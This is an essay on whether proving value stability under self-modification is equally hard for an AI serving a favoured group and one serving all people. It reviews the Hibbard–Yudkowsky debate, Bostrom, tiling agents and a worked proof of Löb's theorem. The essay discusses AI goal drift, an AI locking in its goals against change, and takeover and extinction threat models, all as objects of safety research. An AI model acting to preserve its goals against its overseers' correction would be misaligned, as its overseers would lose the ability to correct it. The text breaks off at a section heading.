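# Is provably safe self-improvement equally hard for an AI that serves everyone and one that serves a favoured group?

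## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A self-improving AI is a program that rewrites its own code, or designs its successor, to become more capable. One fear is that its goals will drift as the rewrites accumulate. Tests give limited reassurance. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that a system that behaves well in test settings may find plans in other settings that its programmers never imagined. Some researchers have therefore turned to a stricter rule, which requires the AI to prove before each rewrite that the new version will pursue the same goals as the old one.

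A further claim is that meeting the rule is essentially as hard for an AI that serves a chosen group as for one that serves everyone. If so, a group that builds an AI only for itself gains no technical shortcut.

The claim matters because a company or government might expect an AI that serves only its own people to be easier to build, and so expect to finish it before a rival project that serves all of humanity. If the claim is true, that expectation is wrong, at least about the proofs, but if it is false, the narrower project has an advantage. Whether the claim is true doesn't settle whether the narrower project is just.

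Nobody seems to have published the claim in these words. The closest published statement is a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), a reply to Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Yudkowsky held that whoever can give an AI any set of values can give it one that represents humanity. Giving an AI its values is a broader task than proving that they survive when the AI rewrites itself, so the remark does not settle the claim.

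### Value sets, goals and successors

An AI's value set is what its builders design it to bring about. A value set is restricted if it counts only the interests or wishes of a chosen person or group, and universal if it counts those of all people. Proving anything about a value set requires writing it down first, and there are two ways to do this in the literature. A goal statement (G) is a sentence in a formal language that is true exactly when the AI has achieved its goal. A utility function gives each possible course of events a number, higher for better, so that the AI can weigh a small chance of an excellent outcome against a near certainty of a tolerable one.

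Two goal statements make a convenient running example. The "list goal" is that every person on a fixed list of 100 is alive in 2100. The "everyone goal" is that every person now living is alive in 2100. Half-formalised, they look like this:

- List goal: for every x, if Listed(x), then AliveIn2100(x).
- Everyone goal: for every x, if LivingNow(x), then AliveIn2100(x).

The two goals differ in one word. "Now" means a fixed date, such as the day the builders switch the machine on, so the present population is as definite as the list. Either goal also yields a utility function, which can score a future 1 if the sentence is true in it and 0 otherwise, or count how many of the relevant people are still alive.

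If all 100 people on the list are now living, any future that satisfies the everyone goal also satisfies the list goal, but not the reverse. The everyone goal is thus at least as hard to achieve, and in practice far harder. The claim instead compares how hard it is for each AI to make sure that its successor keeps its goal. A doctor with 100 patients has a lighter job than a doctor with eight billion, but it may be just as hard for either to make sure that a replacement will look after the same patients.

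The technical literature calls the replacement a successor, meaning the program that acts after a self-modification. In a self-modification, an AI either changes its own program or builds a new program to take over. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) treats the two cases together, on the grounds that an agent that hands its work to a second agent faces the same issues as a machine that edits its own source code.

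We can expect an AI to guard its values without any special provision only if it foresees the results of its self-modifications and judges the future by its present utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows this by formalising the argument that a successor with other goals would be bad for the AI's current goals.

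### Theories, proofs and soundness

To prove anything, an AI needs a theory, which we call T. A theory consists of axioms, which are sentences taken as starting points, and rules of inference, which allow new sentences to be derived from earlier ones. A proof in T is a finite list of sentences in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Suppose the axioms include "Ann is on the list" and "if Ann is on the list, the machine guards Ann". The AI can then use a rule to derive "the machine guards Ann". A simple program can check a proof line by line without understanding the sentences, which is a large part of why proof is appealing as a safeguard.

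A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true or, in a weaker version, if everything it proves of some stated kind is true. A sound theory is always consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. If T contains the false axiom that a certain vaccine never fails, T may still be consistent, but an AI that relied on T could prove, without any formal error, the false conclusion that a successor which hands out the vaccine will keep everyone alive.

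A successor also reasons from a theory. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* states the requirement that a machine about to rewrite itself should be sure that any theorem it proves after the change will be true. The machine then faces the Löbian obstacle, which is that an agent reasoning in a theory cannot use a general argument to approve a successor that relies on the same theory.

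The strict rule demands provable stability, which means that each self-modification comes with a proof that the successor will still pursue the original values. Those values may be good or mistaken, and provable stability would preserve them either way. *What I Think, If Not Why*, a blog post on how a rapid self-improvement might go, describes a default case in which an AI first changes itself haphazardly and its values may drift. Once the AI is clever enough for guaranteed self-improvement, its values freeze permanently, whatever they have become by then.

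### Three tasks inside one difficulty

People who say that building a safe self-improving AI is hard often have several tasks in mind at once. Keeping means holding a given set of values fixed through every rewrite, and it is the only one of these tasks that provable stability covers. Combining, or aggregation, means turning several people's preferences into a single set of values. Stating means writing the values down in a form that a machine can use, or arranging for the machine to learn them.

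Earlier authors divided the problem differently. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), an essay proposing that an AI act on the wishes people would share if they knew more and thought longer, listed three problems: maintaining an invariant in a self-modifying goal system, choosing something nice to do with the AI, and designing a framework for an invariant that does not wipe out the human species. The first is the keeping problem, and the other two overlap with both combining and stating. Soares and Fallenstein separated designing an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has from formally specifying beneficial goals, and added a third problem, designing an agent that cooperates while its programmers correct it. They described the reliable agent as one with an architecture that people can align with at least "some end goal", which leaves the goal unspecified, as one would expect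 of a pure keeping problem.

The two running goals were chosen to avoid most of the other work. Nobody has to combine people's wishes, since each goal treats the survival of each relevant person alike and ignores every other wish. The builders must still connect the words "person" and "alive" with whatever model of the world the AI uses. Soares and Fallenstein showed that this is difficult even for a goal as simple as the amount of diamond in the AI's surroundings, because the goal is defined in terms of atoms and the AI's model may not be. Both running goals use the same two words, so they share this difficulty.

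With richer value sets, the job depends on group size in a less obvious way. An AI that serves two or more people must combine different people's preferences, and only an AI for a single person avoids this task. An AI for most favoured groups therefore has to do it, much as an AI for everyone does.

### What "the same difficulty" could mean

The claim that the restricted and universal projects are equally hard may mean that the same theorem is an obstacle to both. This reading, the shared obstacle, is the weakest, because the two projects can get around the theorem in different ways, one of which may work only for goals of a particular form.

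A stronger assertion is that one solution would serve both goals, so a method that safely preserved the list goal through a thousand rewrites would also preserve the everyone goal, with no new ideas. Any method that works for either goal must then work for the other, because a technique that worked only for restricted goals would be the shortcut that the claim rules out.

The claim may instead mean that the two projects as a whole take equal effort. Combining and stating then count too, so a shared solution to keeping no longer settles the question. As an invented example, suppose keeping takes 90 units of effort for either AI, and the rest takes 10 for the AI that serves the list of 100 and 30 for the one that serves everyone. The totals are 100 and 120, and "essentially as hard" is a fair description. If keeping instead takes 10 units, and the rest takes 90 and 270, the totals are 100 and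 280, even though keeping is still equally hard for both.

It is open to dispute which set of figures is closer to the truth. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky called maintaining a well-specified invariant "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint" and ranked it as the easiest of his problems. If he was right, the fact that this step is equally hard for both projects tells us little about whether they are equally hard overall. But nine years later he and Marcello Herreshoff published on the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates for agents of this kind, which makes maintaining an invariant look harder than he had supposed. His hardest problem, an invariant that does not destroy the human species, would also apply to both projects, since an AI that destroyed the species would kill the favoured group too.

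### The replacement test

We can test for the shared obstacle and the shared solution fairly mechanically. We take a proof about self-modifying agents, mark every line that uses the goal, and substitute first the list goal and then the everyone goal. If every step still follows under both substitutions, the theorem holds for both projects. If a step fails for one of them, we need to find out which property of the goal the step relied on, and whether that property is related to the number of people served.

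*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* leaves little to check, because it represents the achievement of the goal with a single propositional symbol, Γ, which stands for a whole sentence and has no internal parts. A proof step that uses only Γ cannot depend on whether that sentence mentions 100 people or all of them.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a gate, a program that takes the present agent and a proposed successor as input and always stops with a verdict, accept or reject. The gate is sound if it accepts only genuine improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. They prove that no gate is both. The proof builds a successor that first runs the gate on the present agent and itself. The successor then behaves no better than the present agent if the gate accepts it, and better if the gate rejects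 it, so either verdict is wrong.

Moser and colleagues prove this for a toy score and then state what the proof requires of any other score. First, the score must depend only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. Second, one possible behaviour must score strictly higher than another. They do not discuss groups of beneficiaries, but one can extend their remark to the two running goals. Let the score be the chance, in some fixed model of the world, that the goal comes true if a given program runs the AI. This score meets the first condition by definition. It also meets the second for either goal, because behaviours such as guarding people and poisoning them give different chances, so the impossibility covers both goals.

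People die every minute, so the everyone goal, taken literally, may be impossible whatever the AI does. Its chance of success would then be zero under every program, no behaviour would score higher than any other, and a gate that rejected everything would trivially be both sound and complete. Group size matters here because the goal is all-or-nothing, and one incurable patient on the list of 100 would have the same effect. Scoring by the number of survivors removes the problem for both goals. We can also assume, without affecting the logic, that medicine is good enough to make both goals possible.

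If a gate accepts a successor only with a proof, checked in a sound theory, that the successor is an improvement, it never accepts a bad one. The gate was also supposed to accept good successors, but Moser and colleagues show that, for their toy score, requiring a proof makes it reject infinitely many of them.

The same test applies to agents that weigh probabilities instead of seeking proofs of success. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them has no motive to change them over time. They sketch a theorem that an agent never strictly prefers a policy involving self-modification if it chooses its entire policy (its rule for acting on each possible observation) at once, by expected utility. The theorem allows almost any utility function that meets a fairness condition, which requires policies that produce the same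 outward behaviour to have the same expected utility. Both running goals can meet this condition, so long as people's survival depends on what the machine does and not on what happens inside it. Both would violate it if a regulator shut down every machine that had edited its own code.

The test shows that a proof works, but it does not measure how long the proof is or how much work it takes to specify the goal, so it cannot show whether the two cases are equally hard.

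Comparing the two goals can also mislead if they differ in more than their beneficiaries. A goal restricted to a favoured group can still be complex. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky estimated that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and imagined a utility function with 245 components, of which a designer working from ten commandments would capture at most ten. An AI that served one person's full wishes would need a goal with all of that complexity, whereas the goal of serving everyone fits on one line.

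A goal can be universal without being open-ended. The everyone goal has a closed population and a deadline. "No descendant of this family ever goes hungry" has neither, although it covers only one family. Suppose a proof that relies on a deadline works for the list goal but fails for "no human being ever goes hungry". It fails because of the word "ever", and it would fail at the same step for the family goal.

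## The dispute over whose values an AI would serve

Yudkowsky's remark about giving an AI "any set of values" was part of a quarrel about regulation. On 9 May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published a critique of the Singularity Institute's guidelines for "Friendly AI", the institute's term for an AI with goals that are good for humanity. Yudkowsky replied the next day, and they argued on public mailing lists for the rest of the month.

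### Hibbard's warning and Yudkowsky's reply

Hibbard expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers costing five billion dollars, which only wealthy organisations could own. Individual researchers would have the decisive ideas, and many would want their AI to serve everybody, but they would not keep control of the ideas. Organisations would buy the research or hire the researchers, and a government might seize the work and forbid its publication. A corporation would then build an AI that valued profit, and a government one that valued political and military power. Hibbard thought only a strong public movement could prevent this, by pressing for laws and an agency to enforce them.

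Hibbard also complained that the guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously. He argued that an organisation could choose definitions that suited it and build an AI that served its own narrow interests. He was therefore assuming that the institute's design would work as easily with a restricted set of values as with a universal one. So he accepted something close to the claim, and it was part of what alarmed him.

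Yudkowsky replied that there was nothing to fight over. People who believe that AIs simply follow orders, he wrote, will think that the big issue is who gives the orders. He doubted that such people could ever build a powerful AI by understanding it. With enough computing power, however, they might produce one by brute force and destroy the world by accident. His argument runs roughly as follows, though he did not number the steps:

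1. Anyone who knows how to give an AI any set of values knows how to give it values that represent humanity.
2. It is not very hard to think of a fair strategy for a given model of Friendly AI, but it is very hard to find a model that works.
3. Anyone who builds a powerful AI without understanding how to make such a model work will get an AI that does something other than what they meant, with fatal results.
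4. Anyone who does understand it would not use it for something as "small and mean" as private advantage.
5. So a struggle over whose values the AI will hold is pointless.

Premises 1 to 3 are technical, and they do not yield the conclusion without premise 4, which is psychological. Suppose a team masters the art and wants to enrich its shareholders. If Yudkowsky is right, it could serve humanity for little extra effort, but it could also enrich its shareholders, so it matters a great deal who controls the team. Yudkowsky excluded this case only by saying that he found it hard to believe. The closest he came to giving a reason was that the art consists in creating a mind that embodies the full human understanding of morality. But a person, such as a historian of religion, can understand a moral view thoroughly without acting on it.

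The claim about self-improvement doesn't need the psychological premise, because it concerns how hard the two projects are, not who would want to carry them out. It does depend on something like the first premise, in which the word "any" is ambiguous. If "any" means "whichever set you like", the premise is trivially true, since you might choose values that represent humanity, but it doesn't apply to a builder who can install only narrow values. If "any" means "even one set", the premise would rule out an easier route for the narrow project, but it is not obviously true. An engineer might discover how to make an AI value the balance of one bank account, which is only a number in a computer, without knowing how to make it value anybody's welfare.

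Yudkowsky would presumably reply that an AI of this kind kills its owner along with everyone else, since he said that people who try to build profit or military power into an AI have not understood enough to avoid destroying the world. The fair comparison is then between an AI that really serves a group, in all the ways its members care about, and one that really serves humanity. The premise that the two are equally hard to build safely is more plausible here, because both need a working model of human values.

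Yudkowsky wanted an AI capable of moral improvement, as people and civilisations are, rather than one with a morality "frozen in time". The universal project would therefore have to preserve a procedure for revising moral views through every rewrite, whereas a group that wants only its present wishes fulfilled would have to preserve a fixed set of wishes. These may not be equally hard to preserve. However, the difference does not necessarily depend on the number of people served. A family might want its AI to grow wiser along with it, and the everyone goal involves no moral growth.

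### The rest of the exchange

On 11 May, Hibbard answered Yudkowsky, who had attributed six assumptions to him, including that AI morality is an easy problem and that officials could tell from a design whether an AI is safe. Hibbard denied ever calling safe AI easy and pointed out that governments regulate nuclear power even though it isn't simple. In his plan for safety, the builders would give a young AI simple values, such as measures of human happiness, and learning would develop these into a model of what makes people happy in the long run. People would need to make sure that the AI learned and reasoned accurately and that well-adjusted people taught it, but they would not otherwise need to control its thoughts. If the builders made profit its basic value instead of happiness, the same kind of AI might empower its owners at everyone else's expense.

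Later in the month, Yudkowsky objected that the version with happiness would fail too, because an AI trained to value happy faces, voices and body language would be satisfied by quintillions of microscopic mannequins. The AI would appear to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard began his answer from the view that intelligence is essentially a model of the world for predicting long-term effects.

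The mannequin objection supports Yudkowsky's technical premises better than anything in his first reply. Hibbard's goal was about as universal as a goal can be, and the alleged flaw would remain if the builders trained the AI on the faces of a single royal family. A profit goal has a similar weakness, since an AI might increase an account balance after nobody is left to spend the money. However, these are faults in how the builders state the goal, and an AI could still correctly prove that its successor will go on valuing happy faces.

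The two men also disagreed about whether a law could help. Yudkowsky challenged supporters of regulation to describe, in enough detail to enforce, one rule that would make a safe outcome more likely. Hibbard replied that he did not have all the answers and that his case rested on the danger of having no regulation. Yudkowsky thought that elected politicians did not know how little they understood. If provably safe self-improvement is equally hard for an AI that serves everyone and one that serves a favoured group, Hibbard's inspectors would face a further difficulty. A proof of stability would not show them whom the AI serves, so they would have to examine its values.

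Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher on the lists, attributed the quarrel between Hibbard and Yudkowsky to their expectations about how quickly AI would develop. Some people expected a "hard takeoff", in which one AI improves itself very rapidly after a radical design insight, and others a "soft takeoff", in which AI arrives gradually. A proof matters more in a hard takeoff, because the AI may rewrite itself many times before anyone can intervene, so its values must survive without outside correction. In a soft takeoff its owners, whether a company or the United Nations, could inspect and correct each version.

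Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished two dangers that Yudkowsky had treated as one. The creators of a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, might build it to serve only a select group. Or a well-meaning team might make a serious mistake in its goal system, giving it the goal of turning the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The first outcome would not be a mistake from the creators' point of view. Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest goal was to serve humanity or "some particular human". He therefore took seriously the possibility of an AI built to serve a favoured few, which Yudkowsky dismissed on the basis of his psychological premise.

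Bostrom also argued informally that an AI has reason to avoid any change of goal that would set back its present one, an argument Everitt and colleagues later formalised. The goal can be the good of one person or of everybody, so the argument applies equally to restricted and universal value sets. But it shows only that the AI has a motive to keep its goal, and an AI with that motive can still be unable to prove that a given successor shares the goal.

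He had a reason for sharing the benefits that does not depend on difficulty. If a superintelligence can provide enormous benefits, even a tiny share would be enough for a very long and very good life, so a group that included everybody else would notice little loss.

### How Yudkowsky divided the work in 2004

A year after the exchange, Yudkowsky described the technical side more exactly in the essay that divided the work into three problems. The question of whom the AI should serve falls mainly under the problem of choosing something nice to do with the AI. He placed this midway in difficulty between maintaining an invariant (whatever stays the same through every rewrite) and designing one that does not wipe out the species. On his ranking, then, an AI that serves everyone and one that serves a favoured group differ at the step of middle difficulty.

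His examples of the hardest step resemble the mannequins. An AI whose invariant is a reward button that users press when the AI pleases them may fill the solar system with ever larger numbers representing its total reward. He included among the ways to exterminate humanity a project that can hold an invariant fixed through deductive self-improvement but does not know how to choose one that does what the programmer thinks it does. Such a project might fully satisfy the demand for provable stability and still exterminate humanity.

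This is why he thought good and bad intentions made so little difference. When people asked him, as they sometimes did, what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI, he answered that it would cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. An AI written by brilliant, well-intentioned researchers with venture capital, he said, would cover it with tiny smiley faces instead. He worried more about the researchers because they were far more likely to build an AI first.

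Yudkowsky then considered the case he had dismissed in his reply to Hibbard, in which the terrorists are good enough to solve the technical problems. He supposed that they are also cautious enough to fear their own errors, and imagined them asking what advice they would give to an enemy who was writing a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, since he would ignore it. They would need advice that each side could accept from the other, and he thought this would lead them to include the whole world's wishes and not only their own.

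The reasoning is ingenious, but it depends mostly on the assumption that the team would be cautious. A technically brilliant team might not doubt its own wisdom, or might not care about being wise. Yudkowsky seems to have seen this. When he asked whether rival projects would have anything to fight over, he first excluded those whose leaders simply want to take over the world, and wrote of the rest, "I honestly don't know." In 2003 he had treated technical mastery as enough to rule out narrow aims, but by 2004 he was treating moral caution as a separate requirement.

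Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, read the essay as advice to ignore politics because designers with evil intentions and designers with good ones are equally likely to produce an unfriendly AI. He did not believe that the institute could finish ahead of Google, IBM or the US Department of Defense. If it did, he expected the American government to take over the project and threaten the staff with prison, and he cited the treatment of George Davida, a professor who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. The claim of equal difficulty makes this worry more acute, because if the same machinery can preserve any value set, a government that seizes a nearly finished project meant to serve everyone can keep the machinery and change the values before switching it on.

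Hibbard also doubted that the extrapolated wishes of humanity would converge on a single answer, because any prediction covers a range of possible futures and the wishes may differ between them. The same would be true of a prediction about one person, although disagreement between people presumably makes convergence less likely for a large population.

His last criticism concerns proof most directly. The institute planned to build an AI together with a mathematical proof that its primary goal would never change. Hibbard objected that any such proof must belong to a formal system, to which Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies. Under that theorem, any consistent formal system that can express a certain amount of arithmetic has true statements that cannot be proved within it. He then cited the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that any machine based on a consistent formal system must be less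 capable than a human being. He thought an AI that could be the subject of the institute's proof would probably be such a machine, and so less capable than the people who built it.

This objection applies equally to both projects, because it does not depend on what the goal is. In this form it is rather weak. The theorem guarantees that some truths are unprovable, but not that "this successor will keep its goal" is one of them. Penrose's argument also requires humans to recognise that the system is consistent, and they may have no way of knowing this if the system is complicated enough. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described a more specific obstacle in 2013.

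### One person's values or an aggregate

In December 2011 snarles, a user of the online forum LessWrong, came closer to stating the claim outright. In *Selfish reasons for FAI*, snarles (2011) asked why AI researchers who cared only about themselves and their loved ones should build Friendly AI. In the discussion that followed, snarles saw very little conceptual difference between an AI that understands one person's values and one that understands a hypothetical aggregate of human values, and used "Friendly AI" for both.

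Another user, DanArmak, replied that the big difference lies in how the AI aggregates people's values. There are many ways to do this, people will disagree about them, and some would produce results that nobody wants. DanArmak added that existing proposals, such as coherent extrapolated volition, were greatly underspecified, and that nobody had strictly proved that they have a solution, or that they have only one.

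The two users were talking about different tasks. The remark by snarles was about an AI that understands values it has somehow received, while DanArmak was describing the work of combining them. Both can be right, although only an AI for a single person would avoid having to combine values.

Doubt about whether human values can be aggregated need not prevent an AI from proving that its successor will keep its goal. If no aggregate exists, or if several do and there is no reason to prefer one, "humanity's values" does not name a definite goal, and an AI cannot prove that its successor will keep a goal that nobody has identified. The builders can avoid this problem by specifying the procedure instead of its result. "Do whatever this program outputs when we run it on these data" is a definite instruction, provided the program always stops, even if the output turns out to be worthless. The AI's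 proof can then be about whether its successor will keep that instruction, whether the data describe one person or eight billion.

A third user, timtyler, objected that some people's preferences involve harming others, and that calling an AI "friendly" for satisfying them would violate the word's original meaning. This is a fair complaint about the term, but it does not show that an AI that satisfied harmful preferences would be harder to build. When snarles asked why the institute's procedure could not be based on one individual or a small group, timtyler gave a moral reason but no technical one.

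In the same discussion, snarles gave two reasons why Friendly AI is harder to build than other advanced AI. Human values are hard to understand, and the AI must grow through a process with low variability so that it remains friendly, whereas the easiest route to a powerful AI might be a highly variable process such as mutation and selection. The second reason is the problem of keeping the AI's values as it grows. Anyone who wants a particular result faces this problem, including the selfish researchers snarles was addressing.

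### Technical and political risk

Hibbard took up the argument again in 2012, this time with Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director of the Singularity Institute. Hibbard's main fear by then was that an AI would accurately learn the values of its rich and powerful masters and dominate everyone else on their behalf. He called this the political risk and thought it harder to deal with than the technical one. He was less worried that an AI would fail to learn what people value, because he thought a machine clever enough to threaten humanity would be clever enough to learn human values.

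Muehlhauser agreed that a superintelligent machine could learn human values but denied that it would therefore want to satisfy them. Its builders would have to make it want to, and they did not know how. Hibbard answered that every reasonable person regards human extinction as the worst possible outcome, so any sensible method of combining people's values would rule it out. Muehlhauser replied that many people believe in fates worse than death, and that the builders would still have to tell the machine what counts as a human being.

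Both men's technical worries apply to an AI for a favoured group. An AI that models the group's values perfectly but does not pursue them is no use to the group, so Hibbard's political risk can arise only after someone has solved Muehlhauser's problem, though it may still be large.

Hibbard did acknowledge some work that leaving people out might avoid. He listed three technical problems: expressing one person's values as a utility function, putting different people's utility functions on a common scale, and combining them. He also noted that some groups want to destroy or subjugate others, and that builders would have to filter out such wishes before combining everybody's values. A group whose members get on well might need less filtering, though members of a small group can also be hostile to each other. None of this work concerns whether the combined values would survive when the AI rewrites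 itself. Hibbard admitted that he had no proof of a solution to the technical problem, and he attributed the disagreement about which risk was greater to differing intuitions.

### Builders who do not mind which values survive

If every builder of a self-improving AI has to solve the problem of stability, then projects that serve a favoured group and projects that serve everyone face it equally. In *A forum for researchers to publicly discuss safety issues in advanced AI*, a discussion of a planned forum for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one participant reported that Yudkowsky now regarded stability under self-modification as the hard part of Friendly AI, a reversal of his 2004 ranking. Another asked whether stability was then a core problem for advanced AI in general, so that research on it would contribute to building such AI and not specifically to making it safe.

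The answer was that a builder who doesn't mind which goals the AI ends up with can probably leave the stability problem to the AI. Suppose the AI consistently improves itself while its goals keep changing. At some point it becomes intelligent enough to work out how to keep its goals stable. Sooner or later it also arrives at goals that give it a reason to preserve them, and it secures those goals before they can change again. The AI is then stable without anyone having proved anything about it in advance. But the builder has no obvious way to determine which goals the AI will make permanent.

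This limits the claim to builders with definite aims. The claim still covers an AI for a favoured group as well as one for everybody, because a family that wants an AI to protect its own members would gain nothing from one that ends up protecting something else. It does not cover builders who want only a powerful AI, perhaps out of curiosity or for prestige.

In intermediate cases, a builder would be satisfied with any of a wide range of final values and can tolerate drift within that range. That might make stability easier to secure, but the width of the range depends on how particular the builder is. A dictator who insists on every detail of a personal utopia has less room for drift than a charity that only wants to prevent starvation.

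### "Aligned to whom?"

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligent AI. They call the question moot for now because nobody can get any particular goal into an AI. They think the first superintelligence would kill its makers and everyone else, no matter whose values the makers had in mind. They therefore advise world leaders to decide whether to build such a machine before discussing what to do with it. They argue that discussing its use now is a trap because it makes superintelligence look like a prize, and governments that believe the first builder will choose the future have a reason to race.

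Yudkowsky and Soares make the technical half of the 2003 argument here but not the psychological half, which was that anyone able to aim a superintelligence would be too wise to aim it selfishly. They accept that disputes over values would matter if people learnt to aim one. In that case, they tentatively favour aiming it at the coherent extrapolated volition of all living humans. They regard this as the obvious default on which parties who disagree could settle, though they do not call it ideal. They also want any proposal to avoid giving nations a motive to race.

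Their argument supports the claim less than it may appear to. If nobody can give an AI any particular goal, then nobody can build either the restricted or the universal version, but one may still be harder to build than the other. In 1900 nobody could travel to the Moon or to Mars, but Mars was the harder journey, and people have since reached only the Moon. Similarly, engineers might learn to install a few simple goals long before they could install anything as complicated as a person's full set of values. Whether a favoured group would benefit in the meantime depends on whether it wanted any of those simple goals.

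## Agents that act only on proof

Suppose engineers have given an AI a goal, written as a sentence G, and the AI is about to replace itself with a better version. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff modelled this situation in a draft paper, which Yudkowsky presented in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). They studied "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The simplest such agent acts only on proof, and it cannot approve a successor that does the same.

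### Where the approval fails

The agent reasons in a theory T and takes an action b only if T proves "if the agent takes b, then G". For example, an AI with the list goal may hand out a vaccine only if T proves that, if it does, everyone on the list will be alive in 2100. No real AI could prove anything so definite about the world, but the model leaves out uncertainty to isolate a problem of logic.

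Building a successor is also an action, so the rule applies to it. Let the successor reason in the same theory T and follow the same rule. The agent then needs a proof in T of "if the agent builds the successor, then G", and the natural argument runs as follows:

1. If the agent builds the successor, the successor will take some action b.
2. The successor takes b only if T proves "if the successor takes b, then G".
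3. So T proves "if the successor takes b, then G".
4. So if the successor takes b, then G.
5. So if the agent builds the successor, then G.

The agent can check line 2 by reading the successor's program. Line 1 needs an assumption, and *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests two ways to satisfy it. The successor might be able to fall back on a slow method that is guaranteed to work if it finds nothing quicker, or the builders might count a complete but unsuccessful search as an acceptable outcome. Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, and line 5 follows from lines 1 and 4.

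The trouble is the step from line 3 to line 4. Line 3 is about T, and says that a certain list of formulas exists. Line 4 is about the successor and the people it looks after. Someone who reads the argument will probably pass from one to the other without noticing, because most of us assume that a respectable theory proves only truths. The agent can't rely on this assumption unless T proves it. For every action b, T would have to prove:

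- If T proves "if the successor takes b, then G", then if the successor takes b, then G.

In other words, T must prove that whatever T proves of this kind is true.

The agent would not need this principle if it knew which action the successor would choose and could check the proof for it line by line. But the point of building a more capable successor is that it will find actions the present agent would not have found, perhaps using evidence that nobody has yet collected. The successor will also build its own successor, and so on. Whoever approves the first version cannot inspect all the later ones, so they need a general reason to think that each version will hold the next to the same standard.

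### Löb's theorem and its proof

Löb's theorem shows that T cannot supply the general reason. It applies to any theory that contains ordinary arithmetic and has axioms that a program can list. Such a theory can express statements about its own proofs, because a proof is a finite string of symbols, which a number can encode. Let □S stand for "T proves S". The theorem is that T proves "if □S, then S" only when T already proves S.

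The proof uses three facts about provability:

- (a) If T proves X, then T also proves □X, because T can verify any finite proof step by step.
- (b) T proves that if □(if X, then Y) and □X, then □Y.
- (c) T proves that if □X, then □□X.

It also uses a sentence that refers to itself. For any sentence S, one can construct a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if □L, then S". In effect, L states "if T proves this sentence, then S". Suppose that T proves "if □S, then S".

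1. T proves "if L, then (if □L, then S)", by the construction of L.
2. T proves □(if L, then (if □L, then S)), by (a).
3. T proves "if □L, then □(if □L, then S)", by (b).
4. T proves "if □L and □□L, then □S", by (b) again.
5. T proves "if □L, then □□L", by (c).
6. T proves "if □L, then □S", from lines 4 and 5.
7. T proves "if □L, then S", from line 6 and the supposition.
8. T proves L, because line 7 is equivalent to L.
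9. T proves □L, by (a).
10. T proves S, from lines 7 and 9.

If T can prove the statement "if T proves S, then S is true", then T can prove S itself. So if T could prove that statement for every sentence S, it would prove every sentence, including "0 = 1".

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this sort proves its own consistency. This is a special case of Löb's theorem. T is consistent exactly when it does not prove "0 = 1". If T proved its own consistency, it would also prove "if □(0 = 1), then 0 = 1", because a conditional with a false first half is true. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove "0 = 1" and so be inconsistent.

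If T proved the principle needed for line 4, which was meant to show that the successor is safe, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove "if the successor takes b, then G" for every action b. The successor's rule allows any action for which T has such a proof, so it would allow every action, including poisoning the water supply.

The agent cannot use the successor's rule to prove in T that the successor will never poison the water. Such a proof would make "if the successor poisons the water, then G" harmless, because the statement would be true only because its condition is never met. But the rule excludes the poisoning only if T has no proof that it would achieve G, and a consistent T cannot prove that any particular sentence is unprovable in T. The reasoning is the same as for "0 = 1". If T proved "T does not prove X", it would also prove "if □X, then X", and so would prove X, contradicting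 itself.

Despite the theorem, the agent may still be able to approve some successors. If the successor will do one simple thing, such as giving out a particular vaccine on a particular date, T may prove directly that this achieves G. But the agent lacks an argument for approving successors whose choices it can't predict.

### The derivation with 100 people and with everyone

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were not asking who benefits from G. To apply their result to an AI for a favoured group and an AI for everyone, we can put the two running goals in place of G:

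- List version of S: if the successor takes b, then for every x, if Listed(x), then AliveIn2100(x).
- Everyone version of S: if the successor takes b, then for every x, if LivingNow(x), then AliveIn2100(x).

The approval argument treats G as a single unit. G enters in line 2 as part of the successor's rule, and no later line depends on who is on the list or how many people are alive. The proof of Löb's theorem treats S in the same way. The self-referring sentence L differs between the two goals because it contains S, but the method for constructing it works for any S. Facts (a), (b) and (c) concern proofs and are the same in both cases. The two ten-line derivations differ only where one contains "Listed" and the other "LivingNow".

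The theorem covers every sentence that T can express, so no choice of beneficiaries avoids it. It applies equally whether G concerns one billionaire, all mammals or the number of paperclips. The Löbian obstacle is therefore what the opening section called a shared obstacle for the restricted and the universal project.

The theorem makes an exception for sentences that T already proves. If T proves that everyone on the list will be alive in 2100 whatever the successor does, the AI can approve any successor. A narrow goal is more likely than a broad one to meet this condition, but if it does, the people on the list don't need an AI to protect them.

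The list goal is easier to achieve, so an AI with that goal may be able to approve more individual actions, including building some very predictable successors. But this doesn't help with the step from line 3 to line 4.

### Handing over to a weaker theory

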